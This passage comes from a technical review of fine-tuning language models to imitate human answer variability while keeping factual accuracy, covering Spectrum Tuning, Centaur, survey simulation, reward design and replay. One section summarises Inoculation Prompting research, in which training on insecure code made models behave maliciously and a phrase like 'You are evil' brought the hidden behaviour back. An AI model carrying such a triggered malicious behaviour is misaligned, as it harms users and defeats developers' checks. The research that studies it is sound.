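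The gap between the spectrum-tuned and instruction-tuned models is harder to interpret. Sorensen and colleagues evaluated the pre-trained and instruction-tuned models with different settings, and they do not say which settings they used for the spectrum-tuned ones. In a separate experiment, they gave pre-trained and instruction-tuned models worked examples and tested them on eight ability tests, including MMLU. The instruction-tuned models were significantly more accurate in only 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in two. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from step-by-step reasoning or the test settings rather than factual knowledge.

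The tests of knowledge and reasoning in the table also gave the models three to six worked examples, which show what kind of answer to give. A model that had learned to continue text instead of answering could still do well on such tests but fail on a question without examples. Better evidence comes from 22 tasks with many valid answers, which software can check. The researchers sampled 100 answers at temperature 1, giving the models only a description of the task. The instruction-tuned models gave valid answers more than 70% of the time, the spectrum-tuned models more than 60% and the pre-trained models less than 20%.

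Spectrum Tuning taught the pre-trained models to answer in the right form without making them repetitive. After Spectrum Tuning, 100 draws from Gemma contained about 40 different valid answers on average, compared with six from the instruction-tuned version. The Spectrum-Tuned model was still wrong more often, which matters to anyone who intends to use every answer.

Training was also very light, since one pass over 38,800 examples in batches of 2,048 takes about 19 updates. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that this was too few and tried smaller batches to allow more. With batches of 256, which allowed about 150 updates, the average divergence fell from 0.069 to 0.063, and the models produced more distinct valid answers. They report ability scores only for the 19-update training, so it is unclear whether accuracy held as the match improved.

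They also applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models. The average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from pre-trained models. The paper does not give ability scores for the versions built from instruction-tuned models. Those scores would be the most useful comparison with Mistral, because Groot and colleagues also started from an instruction-tuned model.

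### Centaur and psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made Centaur by tuning a larger pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Their data set, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments, about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, every choice and any feedback. The loss counted only the participant's responses, so Centaur did not learn to write the instructions.

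Training used a rank-8 adapter with 0.15% as many weights as the original model. The researchers held back 10% of the participants for testing and trained on the rest of the data once, in batches of 32. If each participant provided one example, that is about 1,700 updates. Longer training led to overfitting.

On the held-out participants, the average loss per response fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability the model assigned to a person's actual choice from 56% to 64%. Binz and colleagues also tested three Llama models that other developers had tuned to follow instructions, reason or play roles, and none predicted people's choices better than the pre-trained model.

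Centaur also reproduced differences between people. In a task that separates people who plan ahead from those who repeat rewarded choices, the simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two, as the human participants did.

The researchers report that Centaur kept Llama's level of performance on metabench, a short test of general ability made from several standard benchmarks, and scored significantly higher on TruthfulQA. They give the scores only in a graph, which is precise enough to rule out a large loss but not a small one. They compared Centaur with pre-trained Llama, so the results do not show whether it was as accurate as an instruction-tuned model.

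The gain on TruthfulQA is surprising, because a model that reproduced people's beliefs should repeat their misconceptions. But Psych-101 consists mostly of learning and decision tasks, so Centaur received little training in stating false beliefs about the world. Many of the experiments also ask participants to choose among listed options, and training on these could raise scores on any multiple-choice test.

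Training a model to imitate people can raise its accuracy when people do better than the model. Centaur outperformed pre-trained Llama in all seven psychology experiments in CogBench, a benchmark that measures cognitive abilities.

Psych-101 also contains tasks on which people hardly vary. In a go/no-go task, where participants respond to one signal and hold back on another, Centaur's average loss was 0.0000, meaning it assigned almost all of the probability to people's actual responses. In a task about revealing hidden tiles, its loss was 1.87, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%. The same adapter therefore learned to be nearly certain in one experiment and very uncertain in another. Such contrasts in the training data may have protected Centaur's accuracy elsewhere, though the researchers did not test this by removing them.

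### Questions on which people agree

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested Centaur on questions that differ from its training experiments. Their benchmark combines 20 collections of human answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as political opinions, moral dilemmas and general knowledge. A model has to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. For human answers P, a model's prediction Q and a prediction U that gives every option the same probability, the basic score is

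S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q)/TVD(P, U)]

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. If people split evenly, the denominator is zero, so the researchers replace it with the average TVD(P, U) over all questions in the collection.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Tuned on Psych-101 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | −0.2 | 16.6 |

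Training on Psych-101 helped at both sizes, but the scores remained low. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Minitaur, the smaller version of Centaur, did better than Centaur, although Binz and colleagues had found that Minitaur generalised less reliably to new experiments.

Centaur was weakest on questions where most people gave the same answer and improved as their answers became more varied. Pre-trained Llama showed the same pattern. Instruction-tuned Llama did best where people agreed. Across 13 pairs of pre-trained and instruction-tuned models, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with strong agreement but lowered it on those where people disagreed most.

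A weak result on questions where most people agree could indicate poor accuracy. If 95% of people choose the correct answer and a model gives it a probability of 0.60, the model will be wrong in about 40% of samples. But pre-trained Llama, the model Centaur was fine-tuned from, already had this weakness, so the result does not show that training on human choices caused it.

The scoring method also contributes to the pattern. Suppose a collection has two yes/no questions, and people split 50/50 on the first and 95/5 on the second. An even guess has a TVD of 0 on the first and 0.45 on the second, which average 0.225. The adjusted formula gives this guess a score of 100 on the first question, where people are divided, and −100 on the second, where they mostly agree. A model that spread its probability evenly over all options would therefore show the same pattern as Centaur without learning anything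 about people.

The score also does not measure whether answers are correct. Two of the collections contain factual or problem-solving questions, where a model gains points by predicting people's mistakes.

The comparison with instruction-tuned models is also flawed because Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. They read the pre-trained models' answers from token probabilities, but asked the instruction-tuned models to state what percentage of people would choose each option. When they used token probabilities for the instruction-tuned models too, those models did much worse, and many scored far below zero. An instruction-tuned model may correctly predict that 70% of people would choose an option, but choose that option every time when it answers the question itself.

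When models are asked this way, knowledge appears to help them predict people's answers. Across eight models, the *SimBench* score had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Factual accuracy and the ability to predict answers can therefore improve together from one model to another, but they may not when someone tunes a single model to produce varied answers.

### Why the results differ

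The table compares these studies with Groot and colleagues' experiment. The numbers of updates for Mistral, Spectrum Tuning and Centaur are estimates based on the size of the training data.

| Study | Starting model | Trained to reproduce | Updates | Ability test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groot and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Readers' guesses of the next word | 9,700 | 55 factual questions, sampled | Fell from 59% to 13% |
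| Kiegeland and colleagues | GPT-2, three sizes | Reading times | 5,000 | Grammatical sentence pairs | Slightly lower |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three instruction-tuned models | Even or natural spreads over valid options | Up to 50 | Conversational tasks | Little change |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Three pre-trained models | Outputs of dozens of varied tasks | 19 | Knowledge, reasoning and instructions | About the same as pre-trained, below instruction-tuned |
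| Binz and colleagues | Pre-trained Llama 3.1 70B | Choices in 160 experiments | 1,700 | Several standard benchmarks | No loss, with a gain on TruthfulQA |

The difference in baselines probably explains part of the disagreement. A pre-trained model has no assistant training to lose, so showing no loss of accuracy is easier for Centaur or a spectrum-tuned model than it would have been for Mistral. Mistral's accuracy could have fallen sharply even if further training had only returned it to the behaviour of a pre-trained model. On the 22 generation tasks, pre-trained models given only a description produced valid answers at least 50 points less often than instruction-tuned ones. Mistral's loss of 46 points is similar, though the tasks differ. Testing pre-trained Mistral on the same 55 questions would show how much of that loss could come from losing its assistant training.

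But starting from an instruction-tuned model does not always lead to a loss. The three models that Zhang and colleagues trained still did well in conversation. Their training was short, and their prompts made it easy to tell when an answer should vary.

Broad training data and clear prompts are therefore another likely explanation. Spectrum Tuning and Psych-101 both mix tasks that call for very different amounts of variety, and each prompt shows which kind of task it is. A model has to match its certainty to the task to reduce its loss on this data. Training on Provo did little to encourage this in Mistral.

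Further experiments with Spectrum Tuning support the idea that the choice of training data matters for matching distributions. Training on 3,900 examples from ordinary ability tests, in the same format, gave an average divergence of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for the same number of examples from the varied tasks. When Sorensen and colleagues used all the varied tasks but trained on only the first output in each example, the divergence was 0.067, about the same as with the full method. The choice of tasks therefore mattered more than showing the model several outputs in a row. None of these experiments tested whether a narrower set of tasks also reduces factual accuracy.

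The number of updates alone does not explain the results. Centaur kept its scores after about 1,700 updates, while Mistral lost 36 points after about 240 updates on true next words. But the learning rates and training data differed, and 19 updates may have been too few to do much harm to the spectrum-tuned models.

Scoring could hide a loss of accuracy in the other studies, since many standard benchmarks count only the option or output that the model ranks first. When predicting a person's next answer on the World Values Survey, the spectrum-tuned, pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma had similar greedy accuracy (43%, 42% and 40%), but the typical probability they gave to the person's actual answer was 26%, 22% and 2%. Rerunning the ability tests with 40 draws per question, as Groot and colleagues did, would reveal any similar difference on factual questions.

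Model size is a less convincing explanation. The largest model kept its scores and the small GPT-2 models got worse, but their training objectives also differed greatly. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Mistral 7B, and Spectrum Tuning left Llama's MMLU-Pro score almost unchanged.

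## How tuning for exact matches reduces variability

Training a model for either variability or accuracy can reduce the other. Loss of variability is common in survey simulation, where researchers often score a model by whether its answer exactly matches one respondent's. Accuracy here means agreeing with that respondent, not being factually right.

### Why the most common answer earns the most

Suppose people who fit the same description give three answers with shares p of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training repeatedly picks one of these people at random, draws an answer from the model, and gives a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If the model gives answer w a probability of q(w), its expected reward is

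R(q) = Σ p(w) q(w)

R is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 for a model that matches people's frequencies and 0.5 for one that always gives the first answer. No mixture of answers can raise R above 0.5, because R is a weighted average of the three shares, the largest of which is 0.5.

Training for exact matches moves the model away from people's distribution of answers even if it starts with that distribution. The slope of R with respect to the model's score for answer w is q(w)[p(w) − R]. At q = p, the slopes are 0.06, −0.024 and −0.036, so an update raises the first answer's score and lowers the other two. The slope for the first answer stays positive until that answer has all the probability. The multi-label loss, however, is lowest when the model's distribution matches people's.

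A KL penalty for moving away from the original model limits the shift only if it is strong. If the original model matches people and the penalty has weight β, the best trade-off gives each answer w a probability proportional to p(w)e^(p(w)/β). The first answer gets a probability of 0.56 at β = 1, but more than 0.99 at β = 0.04.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also favors common answers. It trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. In survey tuning, the chosen answer is the respondent's own and the rejected one is a different answer from someone else. If that other person is picked at random from those who answered differently, the first answer in the example is chosen over the second 1.4 times as often as the reverse. With a typical DPO penalty weight of 0.05, the loss is lowest when the odds of the first answer over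 the second are about 840 (1.4^20) times those in the original model. A short training run would stop well before that but would shift the odds in the same direction.

### The World Values Survey

Ziaei measured agreement and spread on 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The pairs cover twelve countries but only six questions. Each prompt described the respondent in about 60 words, including age, country, religion, trust in others and position on two broad value scales. Ziaei tested eleven models without survey tuning and five tuned on answers to 15 other questions from the survey.

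One tuning method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that draws several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Tulu 3 is a series of assistant models that another team built from Llama 3.1. The table shows the main results.

| Model or rule | Agreement with respondents | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
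| Most common answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 | not given |
| Most common answer to each question in each country | 63.2% | 0 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after supervised instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 70B, final version | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 70B after DPO, then survey tuning with DPO | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
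| Qwen 3.5 9B, no survey tuning | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised survey tuning | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, survey tuning with DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, GRPO with exact-match reward | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, GRPO with frequency reward | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

The most accurate model's answers had half the spread of human answers. Its 57.9% accuracy is only 5.3 points better than giving every respondent in the world the same answer to each question. Always giving each country's most common answer scores higher, though that rule has an unfair advantage because it takes those answers from the test data.

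Most of the loss of spread happened before any survey tuning. The first stage of instruction tuning cut the ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and raised agreement by only 0.9 points, though Ziaei had to give the pre-trained model a plainer prompt, which may explain part of the change. The pre-trained Llama varied too much, so a smaller cut would have been an improvement. Later stages made little difference. Sorensen and colleagues likewise found that instruction-tuned models were usually further from human distributions than pre-trained ones.

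The loss was very uneven across countries. The most accurate model kept 70% to 87% of the spread within Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 16% within Ethiopia and 11% within Nigeria. Agreement rates don't reflect this difference, since agreement was higher for Nigeria (60.9%) than for Britain (53.5%). The model answered 1 ("never") for all 1,544 respondents when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. It agreed with 79% of them, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on the ten-point scale.

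Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model gives one answer per description, because people who fit the same description still differ. Ziaei estimated that predicting the average answer for each description would give a spread ratio of about 0.31. The ratios for the five Western countries were well above that, but those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below it, so for those three the model missed differences that the descriptions could have predicted. Training with squared error leads models to predict averages, though Ziaei partly blames cross-entropy, the usual training loss. A model trained with cross-entropy can keep the spread for each description, but that spread is lost when the software takes only the most probable answer.

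Sampling should restore that spread if the model still has it. But at a temperature of 1, only 3.7% of the most accurate model's answers changed, and the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For the Qwen model tuned with DPO, 7.1% changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Both models evidently gave nearly all the probability to one answer per description, as the calculation for DPO would suggest. Ziaei did not repeat the test on the models without survey tuning, which may have concentrated probability almost as much. The supervised Qwen model was not tested this way either, and it may have kept more variety than its most probable answers show.

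Mixing two models recovered part of the spread. For each respondent, Ziaei used the tuned Tulu model with probability 0.95 and otherwise Qwen 3.5 9B without survey tuning. Ziaei calls the Qwen model unaligned, although it is instruction-tuned. On 8,005 pairs not used to choose the 0.95 probability, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but agreement also fell, from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

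Nigeria's gain may look better than it is, because a few extreme answers can raise the ratio a lot. Suppose every simulated Nigerian answers 1 to the question about wife-beating, and 5% of those answers then change to 10. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.96, close to the 1.99 among real Nigerians, even though the simulated answers include only two points on the scale.

### Rewards based on human frequencies

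Ziaei's exact-match reward, which included a smaller penalty for near misses, hardly changed Qwen. Ziaei attributes this to similar respondents giving different answers, which makes the reward too noisy to learn from. The frequency reward, meant to restore the spread, scored each sampled answer by its share among people in the respondent's country, divided by the share of the most common answer. Agreement rose to 47.5%, but the spread ratio fell to 0.21.

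In the three-answer example, the frequency reward is 1 for the first answer, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. A model that matches people's answer frequencies averages 0.76, and one that always gives the first answer averages 1. The frequency reward is the exact-match reward averaged over respondents and rescaled, so it favors the same answer with much less noise. Its result is therefore the study's best evidence that rewarding exact matches removes variability.

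A reward that preserves variability has to depend on how often the model already gives each answer. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward for answer w is p(w) − q(w), the share of people who give it minus the model's share, training reduces the squared difference between the two distributions. Every answer earns 0 once the shares match. Suppose people's shares for three answers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The first answer earns −0.4 and the second earns 0.2. The third would also earn 0.2, but the model never produces it, so training cannot reinforce it directly. The reward is therefore hard to use for restoring answers that a model has stopped giving.

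Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a reward of this kind with exact match in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*. They trained Qwen3-4B on American opinion surveys and compared its running answer frequencies with those of people in the same demographic groups. The table gives results for new respondents on the training questions, with eight sampled answers per prompt.

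| Model or rule | Agreement with respondents | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 39.9% | 0.169 |
| Exact-match reward | 51.6% | 0.104 |
| Exact-match and distribution rewards | 52.4% | 0.068 |
| Supervised training on group distributions | 47.2% | 0.0075 |
| Random draws from all respondents' answers to the question | 46.4% | 0.0071 |

Adding the distribution reward cut the divergence by 34.5% without lowering agreement. On questions that were not in the training data, it cut the divergence by 14.6%, and agreement was 53.1%, compared with 53.5% without it. The supervised model matched the distributions almost perfectly, but its agreement was about five points lower. It also learned little about how groups differ. Its correlation with people's group differences was 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the combined reward. The supervised model used a different prompt and did not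 write out its reasoning, so the training objective may not explain the whole five points.

### When agreement and distributions both improve

*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that tuning improved both measures. Its researchers tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 826,000 examples, mostly people's moves in economic games and answers to a personality questionnaire. For people not in the training data, the Wasserstein distance fell by 46% to 63%, and individual-level scores improved by 4% to 12.3%. These are relative changes averaged over groups of tasks. A few results got worse; for example, Llama's average error in predicting a player's move from the same person's moves in other games rose from 26.4 to 27.8 on a 100-point scale.

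These gains are consistent with the reward derivation because an untuned model may do poorly on both measures. The table uses the earlier example, in which people's shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Model's probabilities | Agreement | TVD from people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 24% | 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 38% | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.5 |

Both measures improve from the first row to the second, but from the second to the third, one improves while the other worsens. Even the model that always gives one answer matches people more closely than the model in the first row. This may be why exact-match training alone improved the distribution in the study by Ma and colleagues, although an earlier supervised stage could account for some of the gain.

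The two studies also agree more than their main results suggest. *BehaviorBench* measures its distributional gains as reductions in Wasserstein distance, and survey tuning with DPO also reduced that distance in Ziaei's experiments, by 20% for Tulu and 28% for Qwen. This distance can fall even when tuning reduces variability. Suppose people's answers divide evenly among 3, 4 and 5 on a scale, while an untuned model's answers divide evenly among 1, 2 and 3. If tuning makes the model always answer 4, agreement rises from 11% to 33% and the Wasserstein distance falls from 2 to 0.67, but the spread ratio falls from 1 to 0.

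But not all of the better Wasserstein scores in *BehaviorBench* are of this kind. In its single-round games, every simulated player gets the same instructions, so any variety has to come from sampling. The average distance in these games fell from 26.9 to 7.0 for Qwen and from 24.2 to 8.9 for Llama. A model that repeated one move could score that well only if most people made nearly the same move.

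The training objective probably matters too. *BehaviorBench* used supervised training, which lowered the spread ratio of Ziaei's Qwen model by only 0.05, compared with 0.11 for DPO. *BehaviorBench* also tested the Socrates models, which another team had tuned on social-science experiments with either supervised training alone or DPO. When predicting a questionnaire answer from a person's demographics, all four models agreed with people about 24% of the time. But the Wasserstein distance was larger for the DPO versions, at 0.93 compared with 0.55 for the supervised version of the smaller model, and 1.01 compared with 0.69 for the larger one.

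*BehaviorBench* was also an easier test of distributions, because most of its test items were in the training data and only the people were new. A model could learn how often people give each answer to a particular item, whereas Ziaei's six test questions were new to the tuned models. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found on two surveys that group distributions are easier to predict than individual answers. This may be why the distributional gains were so much larger than the individual ones.

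The conflict between matching individual answers and preserving human variability shrinks as the prompt contains more information about each person. If each description fully determined a person's answers, a perfect model would match every respondent and reproduce the full spread of human answers while giving only one answer per description. The tuned Qwen model in *BehaviorBench* correctly predicted 28.4% of questionnaire answers from demographics alone and 44.7% when it also had the person's answers to other items.

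### What carries over to factual questions

When a question has a single answer and the reference is that answer, the exact-match reward causes no conflict. The expected reward is then the model's sampled accuracy, and the model should give the correct answer all the probability. The trade-off in Ziaei's results exists because people disagree, so it is not evidence that models with more varied opinions know fewer facts.

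If the reference is a random person's answer, the expected reward is highest for the answer most people believe. Training therefore moves the model's sampled accuracy towards 100% when 60% of people know a fact, and towards zero when only 40% know it and the rest share one mistake.

Rewarding correct answers can also reduce variety unrelated to correctness. Kulkarni and colleagues first tuned a model to solve mathematics problems in a nearly even mix of five languages, then rewarded it only for correct answers. The model then wrote mainly in Chinese on one set of problems and mainly in Spanish on another. The evidence that such training narrows opinions is weaker. Tulu 3's last training stage also rewarded answers that software could check, and it lowered the spread ratio on Ziaei's survey questions only from 0.64 to 0.60.

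*BehaviorBench* tests accuracy on single-answer questions with 124 multiple-choice problems from the International Economics Olympiad. After tuning, Llama's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 73.0%. Qwen's fell from 73.9% to 53.3%, although its match to human distributions had improved by about 60%. The standard error of each change is about 6 points if the results before and after are independent, so Llama's rise could be due to chance, but Qwen's fall almost certainly is not. The researchers suspect that the tuned Qwen model had stopped reasoning step by step, because its outputs had become much shorter. Its training data contained no problems from the contest. The two supervised Socrates models scored 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that they no longer answered in the required form.

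## Keeping accuracy during training

A developer can protect accuracy by choosing a suitable starting model, labels, prompts and training loss. Researchers have tested most of these choices only on related problems, such as teaching a model new facts, and have rarely measured human variability and factual accuracy in the same experiment.

### Starting model

Starting from a pre-trained model avoids the risk of losing assistant training, since the model has had none, but the spectrum-tuned models still scored well below the instruction-tuned versions on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

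Instruction tuning makes a model less responsive to examples in the prompt. Sorensen and colleagues gave models several outputs from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and had them predict the next. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. A pre-trained model is therefore a better starting point than an instruction-tuned one for simulating particular people from their earlier answers. Spectrum Tuning kept models responsive to the examples, with accuracy equal to the pre-trained model's in ten of 15 comparisons, higher in three and lower in two.

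Tuning may also have to restore more variety in larger models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights write stories, and measured how much features such as setting and genre varied. Larger pre-trained models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones.

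Sorensen and colleagues measured both variability and accuracy, but they used standard benchmarks rather than sampling repeated answers to factual questions. A pre-trained model is a suitable starting point if the fine-tuned model only has to imitate people. If it also has to answer users' questions, an instruction-tuned model is probably a better starting point, as long as the training includes something to maintain its accuracy.

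### Labels

The labels determine which distribution the model learns. A developer can train on all the answers, on the most common answer, or on the answers that remain after removing errors. If V is the set of valid answers to a prompt, the last option rescales people's shares to

p_valid(w) = p(w) / Σ p(v), summed over v in V

for each valid answer, and gives every other answer a share of zero. The table shows what a perfectly trained model would learn from each kind of label.

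| Labels | Accuracy if 70% of people know the fact | Accuracy if 40% know it and 60% share one mistake | Opinions split 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 70% | 40% | Full spread |
| Most common answer | 100% | 0% | First answer only |
| Errors removed | 100% | 100% | Full spread |

Removing errors looks best in all three columns, but it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Dropping every answer that only one person gave is a simple shortcut, but it would delete 11 of the 35 guesses listed for the rumblings prompt, including good words such as "people". Removing errors also defeats the purpose if the model is supposed to make human mistakes.

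The evidence covers only parts of this choice. Groot and colleagues matched readers more closely by training on all the guesses than on only the most common one, but they did not test the model trained on the most common guess on factual questions. Zuo and colleagues found that removing errors improved later fine-tuning on natural language inference, which is a related problem. For open-ended prompts, training on all the answers is the natural choice. For factual questions, the right labels depend on whether the user wants a typical answer or the correct one, and the model can distinguish these cases only if the prompt specifies which is wanted.

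### Marking the prompt

A marker is a phrase that tells the model which kind of answer to give. Suppose 70% of a group can complete the ATP prompt. Without a marker, equal training on the group's answers and on the correct answer would settle at a probability of 0.85 for "mitochondrion", which is too high for imitation and too low for accuracy. With markers, the loss for that prompt c has two separate targets:

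L = −Σ p(w | c) log q(w | typical, c) − log q(w_correct | correct, c)

The model can then learn to give the correct answer a probability of 0.70 when the marker specifies a typical answer and nearly 1 when it specifies the correct one.

Researchers have tried markers on a related problem, keeping an unwanted behaviour out of a model's ordinary answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training models on insecure code, which can make them behave maliciously in general. When the training examples included the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models did not later behave maliciously under an ordinary system prompt or without one.

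But the behaviour was still there, and the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back. "You write insecure code" did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect. By analogy, a user who writes "Give the correct answer, not a typical one" might get a typical answer because the request resembles the marker.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts by the internal state they produce in the tuned model just before it responds. Prompts whose states were closer to those from training brought back more of the suppressed behaviour. Similarity of internal state predicted this effect better than similarity of wording or meaning, so wording alone is not a reliable guide. The study covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, and its evidence is correlational.

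The prompts chosen for the unmarked examples may help tie varied answers more specifically to the marker. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) puts a marker, such as "You write every response in ALL CAPS", on examples that show an unwanted trait. It divides the clean examples about equally among neutral prompts, unrelated statements, prompts that mean the opposite of the marker, and direct negations of it. A developer could copy this design by putting "Answer as a typical person would" on the human answers and spreading the correct answers over ordinary questions, unrelated statements, "Give the correct answer" and "Do not answer as a typical person would". The training data would then include prompts that are worded like the marker but don't call for varied answers.

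The prompt format can also serve as a marker. Sorensen and colleagues replaced the usual chat roles of system, user and assistant with description, input and output. Their models started from pre-trained weights, so the results don't show whether a separate format protects an assistant's accuracy.

### Replaying earlier abilities

Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training, so each update has to preserve old answers while fitting new ones. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested replay on three instruction-tuned models with about 4 billion weights. They trained each model on 9,600 questions and answers about either energy and engineering or recent biomedical articles.

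Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on four tests that require written answers by 35 points on average, but lowered MMLU, which is scored from the probabilities of the answer options, by only 0.4. The models had become terse. Their median reply on IFEval, the instruction-following test, shrank from 190 words to 20, in line with training answers that averaged about 30 tokens. Provo's one-word guesses are even shorter, so training on them could have a similar effect.

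To prevent this, Shi and colleagues had the original model answer 9,600 general instructions once, covering instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. Each update then combined 32 new examples with 32 of these saved answers, using the loss

L = L_new + λ · average KL(p₀‖q)

Here p₀ is the original model's distribution for the next token, q is the tuned model's, and the average covers the token positions in the saved answers. The weight λ was 0.25. At each position, the slope of the KL term with respect to a token's score is q − p₀, which is zero when the two models agree.

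The researchers also applied the constraint to other text instead and tried other targets. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the three models and two subjects. The last column shows the gain in correct answers to questions about the new facts.

| Replayed material | IFEval | MMLU | Average decline on five tests | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | −0.4 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
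| New training answers, with a KL penalty | −43.3 | +0.1 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text the original model wrote without a prompt | −14.2 | −0.8 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Instructions with the data set's answers | −7.4 | −5.3 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Instructions with the original model's answers, as ordinary training text | −4.0 | −0.9 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Instructions with the original model's answers, with a KL penalty | −2.6 | −1.3 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

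The source of the replayed answers mattered more than the form of the loss. Replaying the model's own answers worked about equally well whether they were used as ordinary training text or with the full KL term. Replaying answers by other writers did more harm, lowering one model's MMLU score by 18.2 points in one subject and 12.3 in the other. LoRA without replay halved the average decline, to 13.7 points, but the models learned only a third as much.

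The weight affects both how much a model learns and how much it forgets. On the energy questions, a weight of 0.25 cut the average decline from 25.1 to 4.7 points for one model and from 20.3 to 1.4 for another. At a weight of 4, the second model forgot slightly less but also learned a quarter less.

Shi and colleagues did not measure variability, and replay could easily reduce it. Replaying the original model's answers to "Name a tree" would train the fine-tuned model to keep answering "oak". The developer should therefore replay prompts whose answers ought to stay the same, including plenty of single-answer questions, but leave out those the original model gets wrong, since the KL term would preserve those errors too.

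The five tests involve some of the same kinds of tasks as the replayed instructions, so the results don't show how well replay protects abilities those instructions don't cover. A developer who wants a model to stay accurate on biology and history should replay questions on both.

### A KL penalty and where to apply it

A KL penalty does not need replayed instructions, because it can apply to any text. In multi-label fine-tuning, the combined loss is

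L = L_Var + λ · KL(p₀‖q)

and the choice of text for the second term is crucial. Suppose the developer applies it to the same open-ended prompts as the first. Both terms are then lowest when q matches a target, but the targets differ, and the best compromise is a mixture:

q(w) = [p(w) + λ p₀(w)] / (1 + λ)

Suppose people choose three answers with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original model gives those answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. With λ = 0.25, the tuned model would learn 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16, a TVD of 0.08 from people's shares. With λ = 1, it would learn 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11, a TVD of 0.20. The penalty on these prompts preserves some of the narrowness that the training is meant to remove, so it should apply to other text, such as factual questions, where the original distribution is worth keeping.

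Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, used such a penalty with a very small data set. They taught language models an invented verb, "blorked", in active sentences and tested whether the models could use it in the passive. For most models, the training set had ten sentence templates with 16 combinations of nouns, or 160 sentences. That little text can easily distort everything else a model knows. At each update, the researchers therefore added a penalty on 100 sentences drawn at random from 10,000, about two-thirds of them from Wikipedia and a third from books:

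L = L_CE + λ Σ KL(q‖p₀), summed over all tokens in the 100 sentences

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For each model and experiment, the researchers ran 150 trials to find the best learning rate and a weight between 1 and 5,000, choosing the pair with the lowest loss on passive versions of the training sentences. They also excluded any tuned model that failed an accuracy check on 50 sentences with real verbs. Human participants had to score at least 75% on this check.

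These weights are much larger than the 0.25 in *InstructReplay*, and the effective difference is larger still because Shi and colleagues averaged the KL over tokens, whereas Wilson and Frank summed it. With 20 tokens per sentence, a weight of 1 on the sum equals a weight of 2,000 on the average. The two studies also used opposite directions of KL. If the original model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.95 and the tuned model gives it 0.60, with the rest on one wrong answer, KL(p₀‖q) is 0.33 and KL(q‖p₀) is 0.56. A developer who reuses a weight from either study therefore also needs to use that study's KL direction and its method of combining tokens.

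Wilson and Frank's study shows how to set up a penalty on a small data set, but not how much the penalty helps, because the main results all come from models trained with it and the sentences with real verbs test where nouns belong rather than factual knowledge. The closest test on human data is Kiegeland and colleagues' work on reading times, where stronger penalties limited damage to the language model but also reduced the improvement in fit.

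### Down-weighting hard examples

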